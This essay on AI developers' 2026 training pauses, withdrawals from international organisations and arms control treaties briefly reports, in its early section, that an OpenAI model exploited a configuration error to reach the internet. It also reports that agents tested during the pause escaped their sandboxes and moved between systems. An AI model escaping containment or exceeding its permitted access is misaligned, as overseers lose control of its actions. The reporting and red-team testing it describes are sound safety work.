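Anthropic gave the developers' version of this reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reports. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

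1. Rivals will not slow down because one developer does.
2. A developer that stops will lose its place at the front.
3. Whoever takes that place will be less careful.
4. Stopping does not make the developer's own work enough safer to make up for this.

If rivals carry on and stopping makes nothing safer, restraint is useless. If a less careful company also takes the lead, restraint is harmful.

Two companies tested these premises in 2026 by unilaterally pausing some of their work. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining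 its next model from November until at least January (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In the passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym (2026)), Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard of security and alignment, not to any incident.

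The premise that **rivals will not slow down** held up, though the test was short. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused" and compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, while noting that no formal agreement existed. So several developers can slow down at about the same time. But OpenAI was responding to its own incident and Anthropic to its own standards, and neither presented its pause as a response to the other's. Within hours of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published a proposal for the industry to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but it did not match Anthropic's delay.

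**The developer that stops will lose its place.** Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its September pause did real harm to its competitive position, although a company has an interest in making its restraint look like a sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks uses up half the lead. He said the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a delay of this length would not normally let them overtake. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which made up for part of the delay.

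The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 16 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to the Chinese edition of UA.News. A broker issued a favourable first rating the same day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the pause. The same article quotes a Semafor editor, Reed Albergotti, who argues that slowing down suits the laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, the savings offset part of what a laboratory loses by pausing. The premise is therefore plausible for a long pause but doubtful for a short one.

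A leading developer might leave because it expects its successor to be less careful, but not every developer that gives this reason can be right. If OpenAI's pause helped Anthropic, it helped a company whose safety framework the Future of Life Institute graded slightly higher. The argument is much stronger when the company that gains is xAI or Mistral, whose grades were much lower. But a pause by one leader mostly helps the next company in line, and the companies nearest the front don't have the worst grades.

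The premise that **stopping brings no safety of its own** has the strongest evidence against it. A company that contains its own agents reduces the danger they pose, whatever its rivals do. During its pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the fix also protected people outside the company. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

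Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, began moving more than 100 other employees, and fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. These are the company's own figures, and a count of vulnerabilities does not show how serious they were. Better security also makes it harder for a less careful rival to steal its models. Both companies could have done some of this work without stopping. In a separate review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found further weaknesses at OpenAI. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

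Even if all four premises were true, they would not justify being the first to leave a joint pledge. Suppose that restraint by one developer is useless in the game above, so the probability of disaster is already 20 percent when only one has left. A developer whose rival has left then always gains by leaving too. But leaving first becomes more dangerous, because it raises the probability from 5 to 20 percent, and a developer gains from it only if D is below about 133, rather than 200. At any higher D, the developers are in an assurance game. The argument supports promising to stop if others stop, and it gives a developer whose rivals are keeping their word a stronger reason to keep its own.

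The pauses of 2026 were a mild test. Each company chose when and for how long to pause, and both were close to the front. Neither had to stop indefinitely at a fixed threshold while a rival passed it, as the Seoul Commitments could require. Anthropic's other new rule suggests how it would handle a harder case. For 14 days after it finishes training a frontier model, it will not use that model to build more capable ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry and wants a law to require it. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competitive pressure and to investors who want new models quickly.

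## Do the others follow?

The others usually stay, at least in the formal international organisations on which researchers have good data, and the organisation normally survives. But these organisations have treaties, staff and budgets, which a declaration on AI lacks. Some agreements are also more fragile than the averages suggest, because a small difference in how much the remaining parties depend on each other can determine whether none of them leave or all of them do.

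### How one exit affects the rest

An agreement may be worth less to everyone once the leader has left. In 1986, when the United States considered leaving the International Coffee Organization, it bought a quarter of all coffee imports, and observers doubted that export quotas could work without it, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024). How much value is lost depends on the commitment. A joint limit on training frontier models would offer little protection if the most capable developer stayed outside it, whereas a rule that soldiers must be able to switch off their own weapons still protects an army that follows it when others do not.

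Parties may also fear being the only one to hold back, as in the two-developer game. With more than two parties, any of the others can cause that fear. A government might care little about what the United States does with military AI but still worry that its neighbour will follow the American example.

Leaving also looks less disgraceful after the leader has done it, and a minister who wanted to leave anyway can point to the precedent. How much this encourages others depends on what happens to the leader afterwards. Walter's *Brexit Domino?* distinguishes encouragement, where voters who see another country leave and prosper may want to do the same, from deterrence, where a painful exit puts them off. Britain's long and costly departure from the European Union increased support for integration in other member states. If the remaining parties to an AI safety commitment offer the leader generous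 terms, they might win it back but also make leaving more attractive to everyone else.

Finally, the group loses the departing member's money and expertise. The UN Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. In such cases the remaining members must pay more or accept less from the organization, which gives another member a reason to leave.

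The others may instead stay and increase their support. Britain and Germany decided to stay in the same organisation because it cut staff and restructured, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) argues that an institution's resilience after an American exit depends on alternative leaders and on the institution's own authority.

After Japan announced that it was leaving the International Whaling Commission, the remaining members agreed more closely on banning commercial whaling, but the ban no longer applied to Japan. The remaining signatories of an AI declaration could likewise agree more closely while the declaration covers less of the danger.

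### A threshold example

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how such dependence can produce very different outcomes from nearly identical groups. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. If 100 people in a square have thresholds for rioting that run from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, only one person riots.

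The same reasoning applies to staying in an agreement. Suppose ten parties have made a promise and the leader leaves. Each of the nine followers has a threshold, which is now the number of other parties that must remain for it to stay. Each follower has eight others still in the agreement.

If the thresholds run from 0 to 8, nobody else leaves, because even the most demanding follower needs only eight others and has them.

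If the thresholds run from 1 to 9, everyone leaves. The follower that needs nine others goes first. Each of the remaining eight then has only seven others, so the one that needs eight leaves too. This continues until only the follower that needs one other is left, and it leaves as well.

Before the leader left, the two groups looked the same to an observer, because every follower had nine other members with it and was content to stay. Whether the followers then leave too depends on a difference of one in each follower's threshold, so we can predict little from the leader's exit alone.

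Changing a single threshold can prevent some or all of the exits. If the most demanding follower in the second group needs eight others instead of nine, nobody leaves. If instead the follower that needs five others needed only four, the exits would stop halfway, with five followers still in. If the leader's exit made every follower slightly more determined to stay, so that each needed one fewer companion, the second group would become the first.

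The first group is also less secure than it looks. Suppose the follower with threshold 4 later left because of an election at home. Four more would then leave, and only four would remain. As Granovetter warned, it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does. A group that holds together after the leader's exit may be firmly committed, or a single further departure may be enough to make most of its members leave.

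Followers probably give a leader more weight than any other single party. If they counted it as three parties, even those with thresholds of 9, 10 or 11 would have stayed while it took part. They would all leave as soon as it did, and their exits could lead others to leave.

OpenAI's competitor clause comes close to a written threshold of nine, since one careless rival is enough to trigger it.

Real governments don't follow exact thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) reran Granovetter's model with simulated people who usually obeyed their thresholds but sometimes acted too early, held back or changed their minds. In one version they departed from their thresholds about 3 percent of the time. Such randomness made the group more predictable, because small gaps between thresholds mattered less. Chance could also start a cascade in a group where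 nobody was willing to go first.

A gap in the thresholds may therefore not hold back further exits from an agreement for long, because some government may leave for its own reasons. Governments can also return by chance, as the simulated people could. These effects grow with the size of the group, so an agreement among ten parties should behave more like Granovetter's fragile original model than one among sixty would.

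### Do withdrawals kill organisations?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested the link between exits and survival using data on 532 international organisations from 1909 to 2014, during which 136 of them died. They counted an organisation as dead if it had fewer than three members, held no plenary meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat, but not if another organisation replaced or absorbed it.

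The study used a survival model, which estimates how a factor changes the risk that an active organisation will cease to exist in a given year. The model compares years that follow a withdrawal with other years, and adjusts for the two world wars and for differences in region, purpose, membership and size. The main results cover the 485 organisations with complete data.

| Who announced withdrawal in the previous year | Yearly risk of death multiplied by | 95% range |
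|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each additional member | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| A founding member | 5.3 | 1.4 to 20 |
| An economically powerful member | Close to zero | Not meaningful |

The multiples follow from the published coefficients and standard errors. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude from the first two rows that withdrawals in general do not kill organisations, even when several members leave. This conclusion is a little too confident. Although the estimates are not statistically significant, the range for a single exit includes a sixfold increase in risk, so a serious effect remains possible.

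Simpler figures support their view better. Only 7 percent of the organisations that died had lost a member beforehand, and only about 13 percent of withdrawals were from organisations that later died. The main result also held when the researchers left out American withdrawals, commodity organisations or the world war years.

The finding on group exits is less settled. An earlier version of *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argued that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leaves, because this signals problems that are hard to fix from inside. The published version found no significant effect. Large group exits are rare, so modest changes to the data or model could plausibly alter the result.

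Of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member, 44 survived and five died, which looks reassuring for anyone worried about an American exit. A member counted as powerful if its economy was in the top 20 percent worldwide or among the three largest in the organisation. The United States left twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011. None of them died, and it later rejoined six.

But the coefficient is so extreme that probably no organization in the data died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit. It does not measure how much such an exit helps, if it helps at all. Decline can also take longer than a year. Australia, which produced 30 percent of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association, and the association died in 1997. The paper's checks over longer periods gave mostly similar results.

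They suggest that exits by powerful states can prompt reform or a later return, and find that organisations were more likely to survive when the departed member came back. Survival partly explains the return, since a state can rejoin only an organisation that still exists.

Exits by founding members are the most clearly linked to an organization's end, though they may be more a symptom of failure than a cause. In 1982 the United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, did not sign the agreement that was to replace its expiring treaty, and the council ended in 1990. By then new technology and oversupply had driven down the price of tin, which the council existed to support, so it might well have ended even if both founders had stayed.

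The researchers tested founders and powerful states separately, so their results offer little guidance when a leader is both. The United States was both for its own declaration on military AI, but it was only a powerful state at the REAIM summits, which two other countries had started.

Other conditions probably matter more to the survival of commitments than a single exit. In *What kills international organisations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni links the death of these organisations to small size, youth, broad mandates and external shocks such as world wars. Youth is the obvious concern for AI safety commitments made only in 2023 and 2024.

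Cooperation can also continue after an organisation closes. *Governance abhors a Vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2024) examined 26 major organisations that had closed and found that 21 passed on legal arrangements or assets to others. Parts of the International Refugee Organization, for example, continue in the UN's refugee agency.

### Do exits spread?

An organisation can survive while its members leave one after another, so evidence of survival does not show whether exits spread. In earlier work, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that contagion, in which one state's withdrawal makes others more likely, is among the main drivers of exit. Withdrawals are also concentrated, occurring in only 90 organisations, or 17 percent of the total, according to Good Authority.

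Exits that spread from one member to another would produce this pattern, but a shared cause could too. The largest group exit in the data, by share of members, was from the Central European Free Trade Agreement in 2004. Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia all left because they were joining the European Union, and none needed the others' example. Five Eastern European states also had an obvious common reason to leave the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization early in the Cold War.

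Full cascades seem rare. No organisation had more than five members announce their departure in any one year. Contagion can therefore occur but stop early, as in the threshold example when one follower is slightly less demanding than expected.

### Do people want to retaliate?

Exits would spread more easily if voters wanted their government to do less when other countries did less. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, studied this with surveys from 26 countries. In a 2009 survey of the United States and twelve European countries, 79 percent of people wanted as much action as possible on climate change even if others did less. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 86 percent favoured action whether or not other countries reached an agreement, 8 percent wanted their country to act only if others did, and 3 percent wanted it to act only if others did not.

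The World Bank asked whether a country "would have a responsibility" to act, which may have encouraged people to give the answer that sounded virtuous. The other survey presented both views evenly and still found a large majority for acting regardless.

Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 American adults, recruited online, what the United States should do if most other countries changed their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries stayed as they were, 64 if they made small cuts, and above 70 if they made large ones. It did not fall if they burned more. If other countries slightly increased their use, 7 percent of respondents wanted the United States to do less in response, while 9 percent wanted it to do more.

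People therefore followed a good example but, on average, not a bad one. If this holds elsewhere, a leader's exit ends the extra effort its example inspired but does not push support below what it would have been without that example. The sample was more liberal than the country, but Republicans in it showed the same pattern.

The example may also need to be unconditional. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries, in which only unconditional pledges increased support for ambitious policy abroad. That is discouraging for offers to pause AI development only if everyone else does.

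People are more willing to punish a broken promise in other ways. Tingley and Tomz told Americans about a country that had greatly increased its use of fossil fuels after promising to reduce it. Half read that the country had only "said" it would cut back, and the other half that it had signed a treaty.

| What the United States should do | After a broken statement | After a broken treaty |
|---|---|---|
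| Use more fossil fuels itself | 3% | 2% |
| Criticise the country publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade with it | 37% | 51% |

Breaking a treaty clearly drew a stronger reaction than breaking a statement, but the broken statement, the closest match to a political declaration, still drew most of that reaction. However, respondents faced no consequences for their answers, and a government would think harder before cutting off trade with a country as important as the United States.

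In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Arias reaches a similar conclusion about American exits. Announcing a withdrawal mainly influences the leader's own supporters, and public support abroad stays largely intact, so "withdrawal cascades are unlikely".

These findings probably carry over better to civilian AI safety than to weapons. A state that holds back on weapons may be threatened by a rival with faster and less restrained ones, a danger it doesn't face if it cuts its emissions while other countries don't. Governments also don't always do what voters tell surveyors they want. Tingley and Tomz wondered why governments did so little about the climate if most people favoured acting alone, and suggested interest groups or bargaining as possible reasons.

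### What leaving does to a reputation

If leaving harms the state or developer that leaves, others have less reason to follow. Schmidt (2023) found in *Damaged Relations* that withdrawing from a treaty leads the other members to ratify fewer treaties with that state in the near future. The effect appeared in security, economic, human rights and environmental cooperation. It spread further to other fields when the withdrawal had larger material consequences.

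Leaving a declaration should therefore harm a state less, since the material consequences are usually small or hard to see. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* that membership makes a state's promises credible by constraining it, so other states and market analysts may trust it less after it leaves. A declaration constrains states only loosely, so leaving one should damage that trust less.

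The evidence that leaving an agreement hurts a state is mixed, even when the agreement is binding. In research that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas summarise, Bakaki and Böhmelt found that a state which leaves an economic organisation is less likely to make a bilateral trade agreement the following year. Peinhardt and Wellhausen found that states leaving investment treaties kept most of their legal protections, because other treaties overlapped with the ones they had left. A state can apparently avoid much of the harm when it has other agreements to rely on.

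None of these studies directly shows that the risk of a damaged reputation keeps other members from leaving. That risk may deter small states more than the leader, since governments can avoid a small unreliable partner more easily than a large one. If so, the consequences a leader faces for leaving would be a poor guide to those a smaller state would face.

### From organisations to bare declarations

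When a commitment has no budget, there is less pressure to follow a state that leaves, because leaving saves no membership fees and the remaining states don't face a larger bill. Staying on the list requires so little that many governments would keep their names there even if few others did. In the threshold example, their thresholds would be close to zero, so one exit is unlikely to make the number of names collapse.

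Carrying out the promise demands more of a state than staying on the list, and its threshold for doing so may be much higher. It could stay on the list while quietly relaxing its own rules. Membership data would not show this, and outsiders might not notice for years.

Declarations also lack the staff who, in an established organisation, still prepare the next meeting after a member leaves. If the state that convenes a declaration's meetings stops doing so, another government has to volunteer. A test that requires ten years without a plenary meeting is slow to identify when such a process has died. Under that test, the American declaration on military AI, whose meetings stopped in 2025, could not count as dead until the mid-2030s.

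The evidence applies least well to companies. A company that keeps a safeguard after its rivals have dropped theirs may lose customers within months, and it answers to investors more directly than to voters. It therefore probably needs a stronger reason to keep a costly promise than a government needs to stay on a list of signatories.

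## What happened when powerful states left arms control agreements?

Of the four major breaks with arms control examined here, only the American exit from the Iran nuclear agreement clearly caused the build-up that followed it. In the other three, rivalry or new threats had weakened the case for the agreement before anyone left. The exits still removed limits on important weapons and, in most cases, reduced what each side knew about the other.

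### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their fleets. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and other large gunships), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. A 1930 treaty extended the limits on the three largest navies to smaller warships.

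Japan had only the third-largest fleet allowance under the Washington treaty, but Britain and the United States measured their own fleets against Japan's. The treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936, and any party wanting to end it then had to give two years' notice. Notice from any one party would end the treaty for all five, so the others could not continue it without Japan.

Japan's Privy Council, which advised the emperor, passed its resolution on the notice ending the naval arms limitation treaty on 19 December 1934, according to the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records' *Resolution of Privy Council, 1, Abolition notification of the Naval arms limitation* (1934). The United States received the notice on 29 December, two days before the deadline. The notice, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), is a single sentence. It gives no reason, and the treaty did not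 require one.

Japan gave its reasons in a separate note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. It wanted to end the system of unequal ratios and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. Saito added that Japan had no intention of "naval aggrandisement".

That assurance is hard to believe. According to Navypedia, a reference site on warships, Japan prepared 24 designs for a new battleship in 1934 and 1935, displacing 49,000 to 68,000 tons. The treaty allowed Japan to design such ships but not to build them. History Skills' *The Yamato battleship* reports that work on the first, the *Yamato*, began on 4 November 1937, ten months after the limits had lapsed.

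Japan's defenders could argue that no great power should accept permanent inferiority. US Secretary of State Hull replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934) that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, and that this does not require equal fleets. His answer was reasonable, but it was easier for the United States to give because it was allowed the larger fleet.

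Japan had a better argument based on shipbuilding. At the end of 1933 the American fleet totalled 1,038,660 tons, against 1,186,000 allowed, but 288 of its 372 ships were over-age (U.S. Naval Institute, 1966). Its modern ships totalled only 708,550 tons, about 60 percent of the allowance. Japan had built much closer to its own limits, so the actual balance was better for Japan than the agreed ratio. In March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorised 102 new warships over eight years (Chambers, *The Vinson‐Trammel Act*). Roosevelt (1934), in *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, stressed that the law approved building "up to and not beyond" treaty strength. The law did stay within the treaty limits, but Japan would still be worse off than before if the United States used its full allowance. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military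 Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, concludes that leaving was strategically rational for the Japanese navy, but calls the government's decision to go along with it risky.

The treaty benefited Japan by capping the American fleet, which the United States could otherwise have expanded with its much larger economy. It also barred the United States from building new bases or fortifications on most of its Pacific islands west of Hawaii. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Japan's naval leaders did not recognise these benefits and wanted an arms race.

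In January 1936 Japan walked out of talks in London on a replacement naval treaty. The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker one on 25 March. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text on NavWeaps) kept the limit of 35,000 tons per battleship but did not limit the total size of a fleet. Each party had to announce its building programme every year and send the others the details of each ship at least four months before laying the keel. If a country outside the treaty built a ship above the limits, the parties could depart from them too, after giving reasons and consulting for three months.

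The three governments soon used that permission, raising the limit to 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told the House of Commons that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure on which they could agree. He said Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present (Hansard (1938)). Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and Italy joined the three-power one in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). On 4 July another minister told the Commons that Japan had refused to give any information or assurances about its plans (Hansard (1938)). The others therefore had to guess, and they guessed too low. Even the smallest design that Japan had considered was bigger than the new limit.

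After Japan left, the other powers kept the naval rules on individual ships and on information, and loosened them step by step rather than abandoning them at once. Germany left in the spring of 1939, and the rest of the system lasted until the Second World War began, according to The National Interest's *A New Washington Naval Conference Could Prevent a Deadly South China Sea*.

The balance of fleets changed slowly. In 1939 the United States had 15 battleships to Japan's 10, close to the old ratio of five to three, and Japan had six aircraft carriers to America's five, according to Chambers. Congress raised the US Navy's authorised tonnage of modern ships by 20 percent in spring 1938, according to the Navy Department Library. It added another 1,325,000 tons in July 1940, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Naval Expansion Act, 19 July 1940* (1940). The 1940 addition alone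 was larger than the whole fleet that the treaties had allowed, but by then Germany had defeated France.

### The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. A 1974 amendment limited each to one site with up to 100 interceptors. If neither side could defend itself, neither needed extra missiles to overwhelm the other's defenses, and neither could attack first without expecting a devastating reply.

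The ABM Treaty had no end date, but a party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States gave notice to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. In its note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited efforts by other states and non-state groups to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and the development of ballistic missiles by several states. It did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty.

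Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, argued that the treaty was made for a time when two hostile powers kept thousands of weapons aimed at each other. He said the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the attacks of 11 September had shown that some enemies might not be deterred. North Korea, which had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, later supported part of his case by testing its first intercontinental missile in 2017. A small defence against such a country would not stop a Russian attack, so Bush could fairly claim that it did not threaten Russia.

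His appeal to terrorism was the weaker part of his case, since the attackers of 2001 had used airliners rather than missiles. Amending the treaty might have been enough, without leaving it. By the end of 2017 the United States had deployed 44 interceptors, fewer than half the number the treaty allowed. But they broke other treaty rules, because they stood at two sites and were meant to protect the whole country. It is uncertain whether Russia would have agreed to change those rules, and the United States also wanted to be free to develop better systems later.

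Russia's first response was mild. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia could penetrate missile defences. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. START II had never come into force, so the United States lost a future limit rather than an existing one.

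Meanwhile, both countries kept reducing their arsenals. In May 2002 Bush and Putin signed a treaty limiting each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. Bush had pledged to reduce American forces to that range when he announced the withdrawal. American allies mostly cooperated with the new defences. Britain agreed in 2003 to upgrade a radar station in Yorkshire for them, and Japan decided the same year to buy defences of its own.

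The exit therefore looks almost harmless over five years, but less so over a longer period. In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons, including a manoeuvring hypersonic warhead and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. He had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, and Soviet engineers had begun work on some of the technology long before 2001. But the weapons fit the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty, which was that missile defences would lead rivals to build weapons that could get past them, and such weapons take many years to develop.

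### The United States and the Iran nuclear agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years, Iran would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and enrich it to no more than 3.67 percent. That is enough for power stations, but a bomb normally needs about 90 percent. Iran would also enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges for ten years.

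The Iran nuclear agreement was not a treaty and had no withdrawal clause. On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would stop taking part, and it reimposed sanctions in two stages that August and November. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored Iran, had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

Trump objected to the deal itself because it did not cover Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, and because its nuclear limits would expire. A defender of the withdrawal could add that Israel had just obtained Iranian archives with evidence of earlier weapons work, which Iran had denied, and argue that the United States should use sanctions to get a permanent agreement while the restrictions still had years to run. Expiry was a serious concern, since the centrifuge limits were due to loosen from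 about 2026. But the United States never got the stricter agreement, and Iran exceeded the enrichment limit more than eleven years before that limit was due to end.

Britain, France and Germany stayed in the Iran nuclear agreement after the United States left. The EU forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, and the three governments set up a payment channel for trade with Iran. Large European firms left Iran anyway, because they valued the American market more. The channel completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. The remaining participants could keep the agreement formally in force, but they could not provide the trade that Iran had accepted nuclear limits to get.

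Iran waited a year before it began to exceed them.

| Date | Iran's conduct |
|---|---|
| May 2018 to May 2019 | Kept to the main limits |
| July 2019 | Exceeded 300 kilograms, then enriched above 3.67 percent |
| January 2020 | Announced that it would observe no limit on centrifuge numbers |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20 percent |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the agreement's additional inspection rules |
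| April 2021 | Enriched to 60 percent |
| June 2025 | Held 440.9 kilograms at 60 percent, by the IAEA's estimate |

By the IAEA's standard, about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent is enough for one bomb if a state enriches it further, so Iran's stock in June 2025 would have been enough for about ten. American officials had estimated that, under the agreement, Iran would need about a year to produce material for one bomb. By 2024 their estimate was a week or two.

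Leaving the agreement also unexpectedly weakened the United States' legal claim to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, allowed any participant to restore the earlier sanctions through a procedure called snapback, which no permanent member could veto. When the United States tried to use it in August 2020, 13 of the Council's 15 members objected, most of them because the country had left the agreement. Britain, France and Germany still had the right to use snapback, and did so on 28 August 2025. By then, Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. The UN sanctions returned a month later, but Iran, Russia and China called the procedure invalid and treated the resolution as expired from 18 October.

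### The end of the limits on American and Russian missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 and inspected each other's sites for another decade. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and in December 2018 its NATO allies publicly agreed. Russia denied the charge.

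On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice under the treaty's supreme-interests clause, and left on 2 August. Of the American withdrawals described here, this was the easiest to defend. A two-party treaty does little good if only one party obeys it, and five years of complaints had not changed Russia's conduct. China, which was not a party, had also built a large force of the kind of missiles the treaty banned. Critics replied that the withdrawal freed Russia from a legal duty that had at least made its missile embarrassing, and that the United States had no comparable missile ready to deploy.

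Sixteen days after leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. Russia proposed that neither side deploy such missiles in Europe, but NATO rejected the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed them. In April 2024 the United States sent a launcher for medium-range missiles to an exercise in the Philippines, and that July it announced plans to station such weapons in Germany from 2026. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 Russia dropped its self-declared restraint on deploying such missiles.

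New START, a 2010 treaty on longer-range weapons, was then the last one limiting US and Russian nuclear forces. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Each could make 18 inspections a year, and both exchanged data every six months. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to in early 2021. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

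On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, though it did not formally withdraw. He argued that the United States was seeking Russia's strategic defeat and had helped Ukraine attack the bases where Russia kept its nuclear bombers. The most generous case for the suspension is that no state at war would want to open such bases to inspectors from a country arming its enemy. But Russia had started the war, and regular inspections are most useful when two nuclear powers trust each other least. The treaty had no clause on suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid.

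Russia also promised to keep to the numerical limits. In the last full exchange of data, from September 2022, it declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States declared 1,420. The United States later withheld its data in response. American officials thought Russia might have gone slightly over the limit during 2024, but without inspections they could not be sure. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, which left the world's two largest nuclear arsenals under no treaty limit.

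### North Korea and the landmine convention

In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one more day had to pass. Many other parties to the treaty disagreed, since it requires three months' notice. Finke reports that the government cited hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution as reasons for leaving. Its defenders could point out that two months later the United States invaded Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons.

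North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, yet no other country has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most members did not want nuclear weapons, and the two most threatened by North Korea, South Korea and Japan, already had American protection. A government that wanted to leave would also find it hard to justify doing so by pointing to a small, isolated state.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice between June and August 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines. The last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026. They argued that Russia had never joined, had used mines on a large scale in Ukraine, and might one day attack them too. Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the convention a withdrawal does not take effect while the state is at war. It declared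 a suspension instead, which the convention does not provide for.

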